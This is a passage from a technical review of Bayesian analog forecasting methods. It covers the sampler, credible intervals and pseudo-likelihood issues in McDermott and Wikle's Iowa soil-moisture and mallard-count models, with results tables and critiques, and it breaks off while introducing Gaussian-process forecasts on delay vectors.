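4. Add a small random number to $\theta_1$ and reject the result if it is negative. Otherwise multiply $e^{(S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}})/2\sigma^2}$ by the ratio of the new prior density to the old, and accept with that probability, or always if it exceeds 1.
5. Draw a new $\sigma^2$ from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters $0.001 + 185/2$ and $0.001 + S/2$.
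6. Use the current $m$, $q$ and $\theta_1$ to compute the weighted mean for the year to be forecast. Add a random normal error with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the five coefficients, turn them into a map, and save it.
7. Go back to step 2.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and a proposal raises $S$ from 49 to 50. The sampler accepts it with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. By occasionally accepting worse settings, the sampler includes less probable values of $m$ and $q$ in the forecasts in proportion to their probability.

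Step 5 needs no proposal because the inverse-gamma prior and the normal errors give another inverse-gamma distribution. If $S$ is 46.25, the 95% credible interval for $\sigma^2$ is about 0.21 to 0.31, so 185 errors determine $\sigma^2$ fairly well, provided they are independent.

McDermott and Wikle ran 5,000 rounds for each district and discarded the first 500, which still depend on the starting values. They don't report checking whether this was enough. A sampler can get stuck when the posterior is selective, because moving from one good combination of $m$ and $q$ to another may require passing through much worse ones. Cucala and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds for two unknowns and still found that their sampler moved slowly when they used a product of conditional probabilities like the one used here.

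This model is small enough to do without the sampler, because $m$ and $q$ have only 345 combinations. Evaluating the formula above for each combination at 200 bandwidths would take 69,000 calculations of $S$ and give the posterior almost exactly, without the risk of the sampler getting stuck.

### From draws to an interval

After the discarded rounds, 4,500 maps remain, and their average is the point forecast. For a 95% credible interval at one location, the forecaster sorts the 4,500 values there and takes roughly the 113th from each end. The forecaster must convert each draw into a map before sorting, because combining the extreme values of the five coefficients would not give the extreme values of soil moisture.

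The variance of the draws has two parts. For one coefficient,

$$\text{Var}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \mid \text{data}) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2 \mid \text{data}] + \text{Var}(\hat{\alpha} \mid \text{data}),$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the weighted mean of the successors, which changes from draw to draw with $m$, $q$ and $\theta_1$. The first part is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the right settings. The second comes from not knowing them.

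Suppose two bandwidths are equally likely, one giving a forecast of 1.03 and the other 0.63, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. The mean is 0.83 and each forecast is 0.2 from it, so the second part of the variance is 0.04. The total variance is 0.29 and the standard deviation about 0.54, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.9. Ignoring the uncertainty about the bandwidth would give a standard deviation of 0.50, so including it widens the interval by only 8%. If the two forecasts differed by 2 instead of 0.4, the standard deviation would be 1.12.

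Within a district, $\sigma^2$ is essentially the same every year, so only the second part can make one year's interval wider than another's. McDermott and Wikle report that their intervals vary in width between years, so the choice of settings must have mattered more in their forecasts than in the example.

Leaving out the random error in step 6 would greatly understate the forecast's uncertainty. In the example, the standard deviation would fall from 0.54 to 0.20. The printed forecast formula for the later count model leaves out this random error, although random variation in the counts still adds some spread.

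### When every analog is poor

A forecast should be less certain when nothing in the record resembles the present. For fixed settings, the model does not ensure this. Adding a constant $c$ to every squared distance multiplies every kernel value by the same factor,

$$e^{-(d_i^2+c)/2\theta_1} = e^{-c/2\theta_1}\,e^{-d_i^2/2\theta_1},$$

and the factor cancels when the weights are normalised. In the three-analog example, adding 0.5 to each squared distance moves the analogs from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.73, 0.77 and 0.87. The best match is now nearly four times as far away. With $m$, $q$ and $\theta_1$ held fixed, however, the weights, the mean, $\sigma^2$ and the interval are all exactly as before.

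Averaging over the settings gives some protection in an unusual year, because a six-month history and a twenty-month history may pick out different neighbours, and the disagreement between their forecasts widens the interval. This can fail if every setting averages a dozen more or less unrelated successors, because all the forecasts will then be close to the long-term average and agree with one another.

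The problem is larger when the forecasts are usually more accurate. If a quantity has natural variance $v$, the average of ten unrelated successors has an expected squared error of $1.1v$. If $\sigma^2$ is $0.9v$, the interval in a year without analogs should be about 11% wider than the model's. If $\sigma^2$ is $0.25v$, it should be about twice as wide. At six months, the Iowa forecasts have errors only slightly smaller than climatology's, so the problem probably has little effect there. It would matter far more for a system that is usually predictable but occasionally reaches a state without close analogs.

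The most direct repair is to let the variance depend on distance, for example

$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_0^2 + \kappa \sum_i w_i d_i^2, \qquad \kappa \ge 0.$$

This form fits the error formula of Platzer and colleagues, in which the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ multiplies the initial mismatch, so squared errors should grow in proportion to squared distances. With $\sigma_0^2 = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.7$, the standard deviation in the example is 0.50 for the original analogs and 0.78 for the distant ones. The sampler would need one more step to estimate $\kappa$, which it can do only if some training years had much better analogs than others. In a system with many effective dimensions, the best analogs are about equally distant in every year, so 37 years of data might constrain $\kappa$ only weakly.

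Another option is to take a kernel-weighted average of the squared training errors at states near the target, as Zhao and Giannakis do, preferably using leave-one-out errors. This would widen the interval where forecasts have tended to fail. It would not help with a target beyond the edge of the record, because adding a constant to all the squared distances leaves these weights unchanged too.

Bopp and colleagues, who forecast daily rainfall, give weight only to past days within a fixed distance of the target, rather than to a fixed number of neighbours. This makes days with few analogs easy to spot. But they still normalise the weights and use a single variance for the part of the forecast that comes from analogs, and they acknowledge that accurate forecasts require close analogs. McDermott and Wikle suggest kernels that take more account of the system's dynamics. These might find better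 analogs, but would not by themselves widen the interval when there are no good ones. In Gaussian processes, another family of Bayesian models, the variance grows as the target moves away from the data.

### Years that forecast each other

The probability of a whole record can be written as the probability of the first year, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The forecasting equation has this form because its sum runs only over the past. Training instead multiplies the probability of each year given all the others, so 1970 and 1998 each help to forecast the other.

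This can count the same evidence twice. Suppose $m=1$ and two years are each other's nearest analog, with coefficients of 1.0 and 1.6. The first forecast misses by −0.6 and the second by 0.6. The model treats these as two independent errors, although both come from the same difference between the two coefficients. If all the years paired off like this, the posterior would be based on twice as much evidence as the record contains, and its standard deviations would be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

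Statisticians call a product of such terms a pseudo-likelihood, and *Bayesian bandwidth estimation and semi-metric selection for a functional partial linear model* (2020) uses that name for a similar leave-one-out product in kernel regression. A pseudo-likelihood normally stands in for a joint distribution that is too hard to compute. Here there is usually no joint distribution to stand in for. Ver Hoef, Hanks and Hooten (2017), in *On the Relationship between Conditional (CAR) and Simultaneous (SAR) Autoregressive Models*, review the condition that normal distributions of this kind must meet to fit together:

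$$\frac{w_{ij}}{\sigma_i^2} = \frac{w_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2} \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

If all years have the same variance, 1998 must have as much weight in the forecast of 1970 as 1970 has in the forecast of 1998. Nearest-neighbour weights rarely satisfy this condition. Among states at 0, 2 and 3 on a line, the nearest to 0 is 2, but the nearest to 2 is 3. Normalising each year's weights separately adds more asymmetry, and so does Procrustes distance. Cucala and colleagues found the same flaw in an earlier Bayesian version of nearest-neighbour classification.

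Evidence from other models suggests that the posterior will more often be too narrow than too wide. Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, simulated measurements at 20 locations and multiplied the probabilities of all pairs. This counted each measurement 19 times, and the posterior was much too narrow. A leave-one-out product repeats the data less, but Arena and Marsman (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling*, used one to fit a network of depression symptoms and found that the posterior still understated the uncertainty.

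Friel (2012), in *Bayesian inference for Gibbs random fields using composite likelihoods*, obtained a less consistent result with simulated grids of interacting plus and minus signs. On grids of 256 points, the leave-one-out product gave a posterior that was too wide, with a variance of 0.0021 compared with an exact value of 0.0016. On grids of 2,500 points, it gave a variance of 0.00021, compared with 0.013 from a long simulation of the correct posterior. The 0.013 is suspect because it is about eight times the exact variance on the small grids, and the correct posterior should have a smaller variance with nearly ten times as much data.

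The centre of the posterior can be wrong as well. Cucala and colleagues corrected the classification model so that it had a joint distribution, and compared the exact posterior with the one from the leave-one-out product. The product considerably overestimated the number of neighbours and the strength of their influence. Even so, it misclassified only slightly more test points, 8.7% compared with 8.4% to 8.5% for the better methods. The predicted probabilities differed more, especially for points that were hard to classify.

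None of these is an analog forecast with normal errors, so they show only what could go wrong in the Iowa model. The effect on the forecast interval may be modest. If double counting had halved the second part of the variance in the earlier example, that part should be 0.08 instead of 0.04, and the standard deviation should be 0.57 instead of 0.54. The credible intervals for $m$, $q$ and $\theta_1$ deserve less trust than the forecast interval.

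The simplest remedy is to train the model the way its equation is written, forecasting each year only from earlier ones. The product is then a proper likelihood, and it no longer matters whether neighbours are mutual. Early targets would have a smaller library, but the reduction seems acceptable. For 1965, the library would hold 50 earlier years instead of 86 others.

Another option is to flatten the leave-one-out product by raising it to a power below 1. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) chooses the power so that credible regions contain the true value as often as they should. In an example with pairs of observations, the power was 0.015, so the overcounting can be severe. Cooley and colleagues also stretch the posterior by different amounts in different directions, and Arena and Marsman build such a stretch into the sampler. Stretching works for continuous unknowns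 such as the bandwidth, but $m$ and $q$ are whole numbers, so raising the product to a power suits this model better.

A third remedy also addresses the problem of poor analogs. Suppose the distance is symmetric, and two years count as neighbours if either is among the other's $m$ nearest. Let $\tilde{w}_{ij}$ be the kernel values before normalisation, and give year $i$ the variance

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_j \tilde{w}_{ij}} .$$

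This meets the condition that Ver Hoef and colleagues review. The weighted mean must also be multiplied by a number slightly below 1, because the joint distribution has no covariance matrix when the weights sum to exactly 1. A year with only distant neighbours has small kernel values and therefore a large variance, as it should. But the variance is now very sensitive to the bandwidth $\theta_1$. Adding 0.5 to every squared distance doubles the variance if $\theta_1$ is 1/3, and multiplies it by almost 150 if $\theta_1$ is 0.05.

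### Equal errors and missing patterns

McDermott and Wikle assume, "for simplicity", that the errors in the five soil-moisture coefficients are independent and have the same variance. The first coefficient, which belongs to the leading pattern, varies most, so its forecast errors are probably the largest. If so, the shared variance is too small for the first coefficient and too large for the last.

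The four stations in a row show the effect of this on a map. Their patterns were $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$. Suppose the errors in the two coefficients have variances of 4 and 1. The model would estimate a shared variance of 2.5. At a single station, the two mistakes cancel, and the model gives the correct error variance of $\tfrac14(4+1) = 1.25$. For the average of the four stations, only the first pattern matters. The correct variance is 1, but the model gives 0.625, so a 95% interval would contain the outcome only about 88% of the time.

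If the two errors are also correlated, the intervals at single stations are wrong too. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1.75 at the two western stations and 0.75 at the two eastern ones, while the model still gives 1.25 everywhere.

Discarding patterns causes a different error. Even if the discarded patterns are only noise, as McDermott and Wikle assume, they still make soil moisture at a given place differ from the forecast. The predicted maps contain only the five retained patterns, so their intervals omit this variation. If it adds 0.5 to the variance of 1.25 at each station, a 95% interval contains the outcome only about 90% of the time. This variation cancels exactly in the average of the four stations, so discarding patterns mainly affects intervals for single locations, unlike a shared variance, which mainly affects those for regional averages.

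Both faults are easy to fix. The sampler can draw a separate variance for each coefficient from that coefficient's 37 errors. This would also change the settings chosen in training, because the first coefficient would no longer dominate $S$. Allowing for correlations between coefficients means estimating 15 numbers instead of five, which is harder with 37 years of data. To account for the discarded patterns, the forecaster can measure how far past maps differed from their five-pattern versions at each location and add a random error of that size to every draw.

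In their discussion, McDermott and Wikle say that one obvious extension is to account for the discarded patterns. They also propose replacing each analog's single weight with a matrix of weights, so that a year could count for more in the forecast of one coefficient than of another. Third, they propose linking the districts in one larger model, because nine separate models don't account for correlation between forecast errors in neighboring districts. If each district's error has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the nine-district average would have a standard deviation of 0.33 if the errors were independent, but 0.80 if every pair of districts had a correlation of 0.6.

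Bopp and colleagues modelled daily rainfall at 174 gauges in and around Pennsylvania, using analogs only to set the general level of rainfall for each day. The remaining variation comes from spatially correlated random fields, so forecasts for neighbouring gauges tend to be too high or too low together. These fields follow Student-t distributions, which produce extreme values more often than normal distributions do. The model's score for predicting the distribution of each day's heaviest rainfall (lower is better) was 11.8 with analogs matched on regional weather maps, 16.3 with maps of the whole United States, and 20.9 with no analogs. All three versions included the correlated fields, so the scores show how much the analogs helped but not how much the fields did.

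## Two long-lead tests: soil moisture and waterfowl

McDermott and Wikle tried the Bayesian analog model on soil moisture in Iowa, where wetness in mid-May affects corn planting and a forecast made in November would help farmers plan. With a wildlife biologist, they later adapted it to predict, a year ahead, where mallards will settle to breed. In both applications, they looked for analogs mainly in Pacific sea temperatures.

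### Soil moisture calculated from weather records

The "observations" in the first test are themselves model output, because nobody has measured soil moisture throughout Iowa every spring since 1915. *A Long-Term Hydrologically Based Dataset of Land Surface Fluxes* (Livneh and Rosenberg, 2013) describes the dataset they come from. A hydrological model uses daily temperature and precipitation from about 20,000 American weather stations to calculate how much water the soil holds. The grid points are a sixteenth of a degree apart, or about five by seven kilometres in Iowa. McDermott and Wikle cite evidence that the calculated moisture varies much as measured moisture does. The comparison between methods is fair because they all use the same values, but the moisture in a real field may differ from the calculated value.

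The soil moisture test used averages over the 11 days centred on 15 May, expressed as departures from the 1970–1999 average, at 4,053 grid points in nine districts. The record runs from 1915 to 2008. McDermott and Wikle trained the model on 1965 to 2001 and kept the seven Mays from 2002 to 2008 for testing. They made forecasts six months, three months and one month ahead, using ocean histories ending in November, February and April.

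They tested four variants of the model:

- BA1, the main one, uses separate EOFs for the ocean and the soil.
- BA2 uses EOFs computed from both together.
- BA3 uses canonical correlation patterns.
- BA4 uses the same patterns as BA1 but compares past soil moisture as well as past sea temperatures.

Three of the eight competing methods also use ocean data: linear regression, the constructed analogue and a random forest. The other five use only soil moisture. Two are autoregressions, which predict each May from the previous one or two Mays. Climatology predicts the long-term May average. The last two are persistence forecasts, one repeating last May's anomaly and the other this April's. The April forecast is realistic only at a lead of one month.

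### Results at three lead times

The table shows each method's mean squared error, averaged over the nine districts. Lower is better. The methods that ignore the ocean have the same score at every lead time.

| Method | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA1 (main variant) | 4.58 | 5.49 | 5.05 |
| BA2 (joint EOFs) | 5.73 | 5.57 | 5.18 |
| BA3 (canonical correlation) | 6.20 | 6.05 | 6.20 |
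| BA4 (ocean and soil distances) | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.12 |
| Linear regression | 5.95 | 4.16 | 6.15 |
| Constructed analogue | 6.22 | 4.03 | 6.05 |
| Random forest | 5.38 | 6.05 | 4.46 |
| Climatology | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| Autoregression, one year | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| Autoregression, two years | 5.72 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| Last May's anomaly | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| This April's anomaly | 9.39 | 9.39 | 9.39 |

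BA1 has the lowest average error at six months, the lead time that matters most to farmers, at 7% below climatology's. Its error is 11% above climatology's at three months and 2% above at one month. The constructed analogue is best at three months, and the random forest is best at one month.

McDermott and Wikle emphasise how often one of their variants came first. The next table shows in how many of the nine districts this happened, in how many BA1 alone beat all eight competitors, and in how many it beat climatology. The last row gives the average number of districts expected by chance if the methods were equally good.

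| Lead time | Some variant has the lowest error | BA1 beats all eight competitors | BA1 beats climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 months | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 month | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Expected by chance | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |

The first column makes the model look better than it is, because four of the 12 methods are variants of it. By chance alone, one of the four would come first in a third of the districts, and at lead times of three months and one month, they came first about that often. McDermott and Wikle also report that a variant came first or second in 20 of the 27 combinations of district and lead time, but chance would give 15 or 16.

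At six months, BA1 and BA4 each had the lowest error in three of the nine districts, BA3 in two and BA2 in one. A forecaster in 2001 could not have known which variant to use in each district, and a wrong choice would have made the error much larger. BA3 was best in districts 4 and 5 but did worse than climatology in the other seven. In district 3 its error was 9.86, compared with 5.31 for BA1. Variants with such erratic scores are likely to have the lowest error somewhere, and testing several of them makes this more likely.

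The middle column avoids this problem because BA1 was the primary model. BA1 beat all eight competitors in six of nine districts, which is much better than chance if the districts are roughly independent tests.

### Seven Mays

The results from the nine districts are not independent, because the districts share the same Pacific conditions and often the same wet or dry spring. The test effectively has only seven cases, which limits what we can conclude from any difference in error.

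BA1's 7% advantage over climatology at six months could be due to chance. Suppose two forecasts are equally good, their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and each year provides one independent comparison. Over seven years, the difference between their mean squared errors would have a standard deviation of about 33% of the expected mean squared error. Even with ten independent comparisons a year, the standard deviation would be about 10%.

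The order of the lead times also suggests that chance played a large part. Forecasts normally improve as the date approaches, but BA1 did best at six months and worst at three. Among the other methods that use the ocean, the linear ones did best at three months and the random forest at one. If a delayed influence of the ocean explained BA1's peak at six months, those methods should have peaked there too.

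McDermott and Wikle suspect that the relationship between ocean and soil is more nonlinear at lead times of six months and one month, where nonlinear methods did best. The random forest does not fit this explanation very well, because it is also nonlinear, yet its error at six months was 9% larger than climatology's.

The one-month forecast can also use all the data available to the six-month forecast. An ocean history ending in April can reach back 24 months, so it can include the previous summer and autumn as well as the winter. If the autumn ocean really predicts May's soil moisture, the one-month forecast should be able to use that relationship. It may fail to because the distance counts every month equally, so five uninformative recent months would make the informative ones harder to match. That would be a fault in the distance, which weighting the months separately might correct.

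### Low correlations and a weak baseline

The second score is the anomaly correlation, which measures whether the forecast has the right pattern of wet and dry, whatever its strength. It is 1 for a perfect pattern and 0 for an unrelated one. At six months, BA1's correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.40 across the districts, averaging 0.23. In eight of the nine districts, the highest correlation came from one of the four variants, but the best variant again differed between districts. BA2 and BA3 each had negative correlations in six districts, as low as −0.54.

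Linear regression also averaged 0.23, so it identified wet and dry areas about as well as BA1, but its squared error was 30% larger. Its forecasts must have been too extreme, and shrinking them towards zero would have removed much of the difference in error. BA1 shrinks its forecasts automatically because it averages up to 15 past years. The six-month result is therefore better evidence for shrinking forecasts than for using a nonlinear method.

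A forecast of the 1970–1999 average would have an anomaly of zero everywhere, so it would have no correlation with the observations. The climatology forecast does have correlations, so it must have used an average over some other period, probably the whole record since 1915. In six districts the correlations are negative, which means the forecast anomalies there tended to have the wrong sign and predicting zero would have given a smaller error.

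How good would a forecast of zero have been? Let $V$ be the mean squared anomaly in the test years, which is the error of predicting zero. Let $F$ be the mean square of some other forecast and $r$ its anomaly correlation. That forecast's mean squared error is then

$$\text{MSE} = V + F - 2r\sqrt{VF} \;\ge\; V(1-r^2),$$

so $V$ can be at most $\text{MSE}/(1-r^2)$. Any method at any lead time can supply this limit, because all of them forecast the same seven Mays.

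In district 7, the random forest had an error of 2.98 and a correlation of 0.14 one month ahead, so a forecast of zero must have had an error of at most 3.04. At six months, BA1's error there was 3.37 and climatology's was 4.04, so BA1 beat climatology but would have done worse than a forecast of zero. The random forest's one-month scores lead to the same conclusion in districts 4, 6 and 8, as do linear regression's three-month scores in districts 2 and 5. BA1 beat climatology in seven districts at six months, but by this calculation it could have beaten a forecast of zero in at most three.

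The calculation assumes that the program used the printed formulas, which sum over all locations and years. If it instead averaged a separate correlation for each year, the limit would not hold. Publishing the error of a zero forecast would settle the matter.

### The soil-moisture intervals

McDermott and Wikle show their 95% credible intervals in two ways. One is a set of maps of the six-month-ahead forecast for district 6 in May 2003, showing the predicted mean and the lower and upper limits at each location. The mean has roughly the right direction and strength. This may have been an unusually good year for the district, because over all seven years BA1's correlation there was only 0.07 and its error was slightly larger than climatology's.

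The other is a plot of each district's average soil moisture from 2002 to 2008, with the forecast and its interval. McDermott and Wikle judge that the forecasts follow the right trend in most districts, with notable exceptions. Some intervals are very wide and highly skewed.

The skew means that different settings gave different forecasts, because the model's predictive distribution is normal, and therefore symmetrical, for any fixed number of neighbours, embedding length and bandwidth. For instance, most settings might predict an ordinary spring while a few pick out analogs that were followed by a very wet one. The paper doesn't report the posterior distributions of the settings, so a reader can't tell which settings gave the different forecasts.

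It also does not report coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. The plot contains 63 district averages, which is enough to estimate coverage roughly but not precisely, because the districts are related.

### A later forecast for the corn belt

Two years later, the same researchers forecast May soil moisture again with a different method. McDermott and Wikle (2018), in *Deep Echo State Networks with Uncertainty Quantification for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, used networks whose internal connections are random and whose final layer is an ordinary regression. They forecast the whole Midwestern corn belt six months ahead, training on data from 1948 to 2011 and testing on the six Mays from 2012 to 2017. They did not compare the networks with the analog model, and the soil data, region and years all differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the two methods, but they do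 give a sense of how much skill to expect six months ahead.

The two-layer Bayesian network's squared error was 9.5% lower than climatology's, and a linear model's was 3.6% lower. The three-layer network beat climatology at 64% of locations. The 9.5% gain is similar in size to BA1's 7% in Iowa. Both gains come from very few test years, so a modest improvement over climatology at six months is plausible but not established.

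The treatment of uncertainty made more difference. McDermott and Wikle compared the Bayesian network with a simpler version that measured uncertainty only by the disagreement among 100 random networks. With two layers, the two versions had almost the same squared error, 3,296 and 3,304. Their continuous ranked probability scores, where lower is better, were 190 for the Bayesian version and 230 for the simpler one. The linear model scored 198, so it gave better probabilities than the simpler network despite less accurate point forecasts. The simpler network's distributions were far too narrow because the 100 networks' forecasts were closer to one another than to the outcome, as analog forecasts can be.

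### Counting mallards from the air

Each May, American and Canadian wildlife agencies send a pilot and an observer over the northern prairies to count ducks in strips 400 metres wide, divided into segments 29 kilometres long. The counts help the agencies set hunting rules and decide which wetlands to protect. Pacific temperatures influence how much rain the prairies get, and mallards that find the southern prairies dry may settle further north.

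*A hierarchical spatiotemporal analog forecasting model for count data* (McDermott, Wikle and Millspaugh, 2017), the journal version of the waterfowl study mentioned earlier, uses this link to forecast mallard counts at 1,067 sites a year ahead. The counts run from 1970 to 2014. To forecast one May, the model takes sea temperatures up to the previous May, finds similar earlier histories of 30 to 60 months, and averages the settling patterns that followed.

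The sea temperature data in this study also begin in 1970, so the first full 60-month history ending in a May is that of May 1975, which is paired with the 1976 count. The library for a 2009 forecast that uses 60-month histories therefore contains only 33 earlier years.

### Three layers for counts

Unlike soil-moisture anomalies, the number of ducks at a site must be a whole number and can't be negative, so the count model uses three layers. As before, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t$ holds the response's pattern coefficients, although the waterfowl paper swaps the letters $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

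The top layer describes the counts. At site $s$ in year $t$,

$$Y_t(s) \sim \text{Poisson}\big(\lambda_t(s)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t(s)$ is the expected count. The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a steady average rate, and its variance equals its mean. If a site has an expected count of 4, about 95% of actual counts lie between 1 and 8.

The middle layer describes the map of expected counts as a mixture of 14 patterns:

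$$\boldsymbol{\lambda}_t = \boldsymbol{\Phi}\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t .$$

EOFs would not work well here because they can give negative values, and the expected number of ducks at a site cannot be negative. In the earlier example with four stations, two EOFs turned the anomalies (3, 2, 0, −1) into (2.5, 2.5, −0.5, −0.5), which is acceptable for temperatures. McDermott and colleagues use nonnegative matrix factorisation, which reproduces the data as closely as possible using patterns and coefficients with no negative numbers. For counts of (3, 2, 0, 1), the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) with coefficients 2.5 and 0.5 give (2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5).

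The factorisation has no single solution. Its algorithms refine an initial guess until they can't improve it further, and different guesses lead to different patterns. The researchers therefore start from a guess calculated from the data's singular value decomposition, which makes the result repeatable but not necessarily the best possible.

The bottom layer contains the analogs. Let $\hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}_t$ be the weighted average of the other years' coefficients, with the same kind of kernel weights as in the soil-moisture model. The coefficients for year $t$ follow a truncated normal distribution, a normal distribution with everything below zero cut off:

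$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t \sim \text{TN}_{[0,\infty)}\Big(\max\{h(\hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}_t,\sigma^2),\,\epsilon\},\; \sigma^2\mathbf{I}\Big).$$

Cutting off the lower tail raises the mean. A normal distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 has a mean of about 1.0 after truncation. The function $h$ compensates by moving the centre down, but as the analog average approaches zero, the required centre goes to minus infinity. The researchers therefore don't let the centre fall below $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$.

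This limit also keeps the model's expected coefficient from falling below $0.8\sigma$, the mean of a normal distribution centred on zero and truncated there, even if the analogs average almost zero. Many of the coefficients are close to zero, so this probably affects the training. The researchers also tried normal errors on a logarithmic scale, which also rule out negative values, but found that this distorted the scale of the analogs.

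The soil-moisture model treats its coefficients as known. The waterfowl model estimates them along with its other parameters, because the counts are a noisy measurement of the expected numbers. The sampler described in the preprint by McDermott and colleagues proposes a new value for one coefficient in one year, then checks how well that value fits the year's counts and how well all the years still predict one another. For the number of neighbours and the embedding length, it calculates the probability of every permitted value and draws one in proportion to those probabilities.

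### Forecasts for 2009 and 2014

McDermott and colleagues tested two versions of the analog model, one with 16 EOFs of sea temperature and one with Laplacian eigenmaps, a nonlinear compression designed to keep similar maps close together. They compared both with a Bayesian model that also has a Poisson layer but predicts each year's pattern linearly from the previous year's. Each table cell gives the mean squared error, then the correlation between predicted and actual counts across the sites.

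| Model | 1999 (hindcast) | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogs, EOFs | 58.8 / 0.83 | 63.1 / 0.70 | 59.7 / 0.79 |
| Analogs, Laplacian eigenmaps | 62.6 / 0.83 | 70.1 / 0.67 | 57.8 / 0.79 |
| Linear model | not tested | 73.4 / 0.66 | 70.0 / 0.78 |

With EOFs, the analog model's squared error was 14% below the linear model's in 2009 and 15% below in 2014. Its typical error in 2009 was 7.9 ducks per site, compared with 8.6 for the linear model. The eigenmaps did slightly better than the EOFs in 2014 and clearly worse in 2009. The researchers say the analog model always did at least as well as the linear one in several other years, but they give no scores for those years.

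The choice of 2009 favoured the analogs. The researchers picked it because that year's counts correlated little with those of 2008, and a model that relies on the previous year should do badly under those conditions. They give no such reason for choosing 2014, so that year is probably the fairer comparison.

The waterfowl correlations look far higher than those for soil moisture, but they are for something easier to predict. Iowa's scores are for departures from the average, while these are for the counts themselves, and some wetlands attract many ducks almost every year. A map of each site's long-term average might also correlate highly with the counts in any given year. The study reports no score for such a map or for repeating last year's counts, so it is unclear how much of the skill comes from the Pacific and how much from averaging several past maps, regardless of year.

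The researchers also trained the EOF version for 2009 on only the previous 15 years, which raised the squared error from 63.1 to 69.9 and lowered the correlation to 0.66. This removes two thirds of the advantage over the linear model, and the correlation is no longer better than that model's, though the researchers describe the result as slightly worse. The prior allows up to 15 neighbours, so with a library this small the forecast can come close to a plain average of all its years. The longer record may have helped by supplying better ocean analogs, or just by giving a better average.

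### The 1999 hindcast

To predict 1999, the researchers trained the model on all the other years, including later ones up to 2014. They call the result a hindcast because it uses data that didn't exist at the time. It correctly predicted more mallards than usual in the north that year, when the total population was the second largest since 1955.

They chose 1999 because it was a strong La Niña year, and they suggest that drought linked to La Niña sent ducks past the southern prairies. But the model used sea temperatures only up to May 1998, when the strong El Niño of 1997–98 was just ending, so it could not match the La Niña itself. If the Pacific explains the success, the model must have selected earlier or later periods in which a similar El Niño gave way to similar conditions a year on. A list of the years it selected would show whether it did.

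The later years could also help for reasons unrelated to the ocean. Wetlands and duck populations change gradually, so the counts for 2000 and 2001 are probably closer to the 1999 counts than a typical year's are. Without a competing method's score for 1999 to compare against, the hindcast shows only that the model can reproduce an unusual pattern when it has data from before and after it, which is easier than predicting one from earlier data alone.

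### What the waterfowl intervals leave out

McDermott and colleagues map the limits of the 95% credible interval at every site and report that a majority of the counts fall inside. If the intervals are well calibrated, the counts at about 1,014 of the 1,067 sites should fall inside, but "a majority" could mean far fewer.

There is a specific reason to suspect that the intervals are too narrow. A complete forecast would draw new coefficients from the truncated normal distribution, calculate the expected counts, and then draw the actual counts. The formula in the preprint skips the first draw, and the published version has the same formula:

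$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mathbf{Y}_{\text{new}} \sim \text{Poisson}(\boldsymbol{\Phi}\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\text{new}}).$$

It treats the weighted average of the analogs as next year's true pattern and so leaves out the error $\sigma^2$, which the model estimated in training because analogs don't predict perfectly. The average still changes as the sampler varies the settings and the past coefficients, and the Poisson draw adds chance variation in the counts.

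The omission has the largest effect at sites with many ducks, which are the sites that matter most to wildlife managers. Suppose the true expected count typically differs from the analog forecast by 40%, and ignore the uncertainty about the settings. At a site with a forecast of 4, the Poisson variance is 4 and the missing variance is $1.6^2 = 2.56$, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the count about 87% of the time. At a site with a forecast of 25, the Poisson variance is 25 and the missing variance is 100, so it would do so only about 62% of the time.

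The program may have included the missing draw, although it appears in neither version of the paper. Adding the draw would widen the intervals, but it would also raise the forecasts at sites where few ducks settle, because a coefficient's expected value under the truncated normal distribution is never below $0.8\sigma$.

Unusually frequent zeros could also make the intervals too narrow. Consider a marsh that is dry every other year, with no mallards in dry years and an average of four in wet ones. Its counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, while a Poisson distribution with the same mean has a variance of 2. The researchers acknowledge that the data contain too many zeros for the Poisson assumption. They call the problem underdispersion, but excess zeros cause overdispersion, which means that counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. They suggest using a zero-inflated Poisson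 distribution, which gives each site a separate probability of having no ducks.

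## Other Bayesian forecasts from embedding vectors

Under the conditions of Takens' theorem, some function maps each embedding vector to its future value. The Bayesian analog model averages past successors and treats the settings of that average as unknown, without estimating the function. Other Bayesian methods use the same vectors but treat the function as the unknown, so some of them give less certain forecasts for states unlike any in the record.

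### Gaussian processes on delay vectors

Stephan Munch and colleagues introduced one such method to ecology in 2017, as a Bayesian form of empirical dynamic modelling, the family that includes simplex projection and the S-map. Munch and Rogers, in *GPEDM package*, provide software for it. The model is

$$y_{t+\tau} = f(\mathbf{x}_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the embedding vector and $f$ is unknown. The prior for $f$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values of $f$ at any set of states have a joint normal distribution. The forecaster usually sets its mean to zero, after subtracting the average from the data, and chooses a covariance such as

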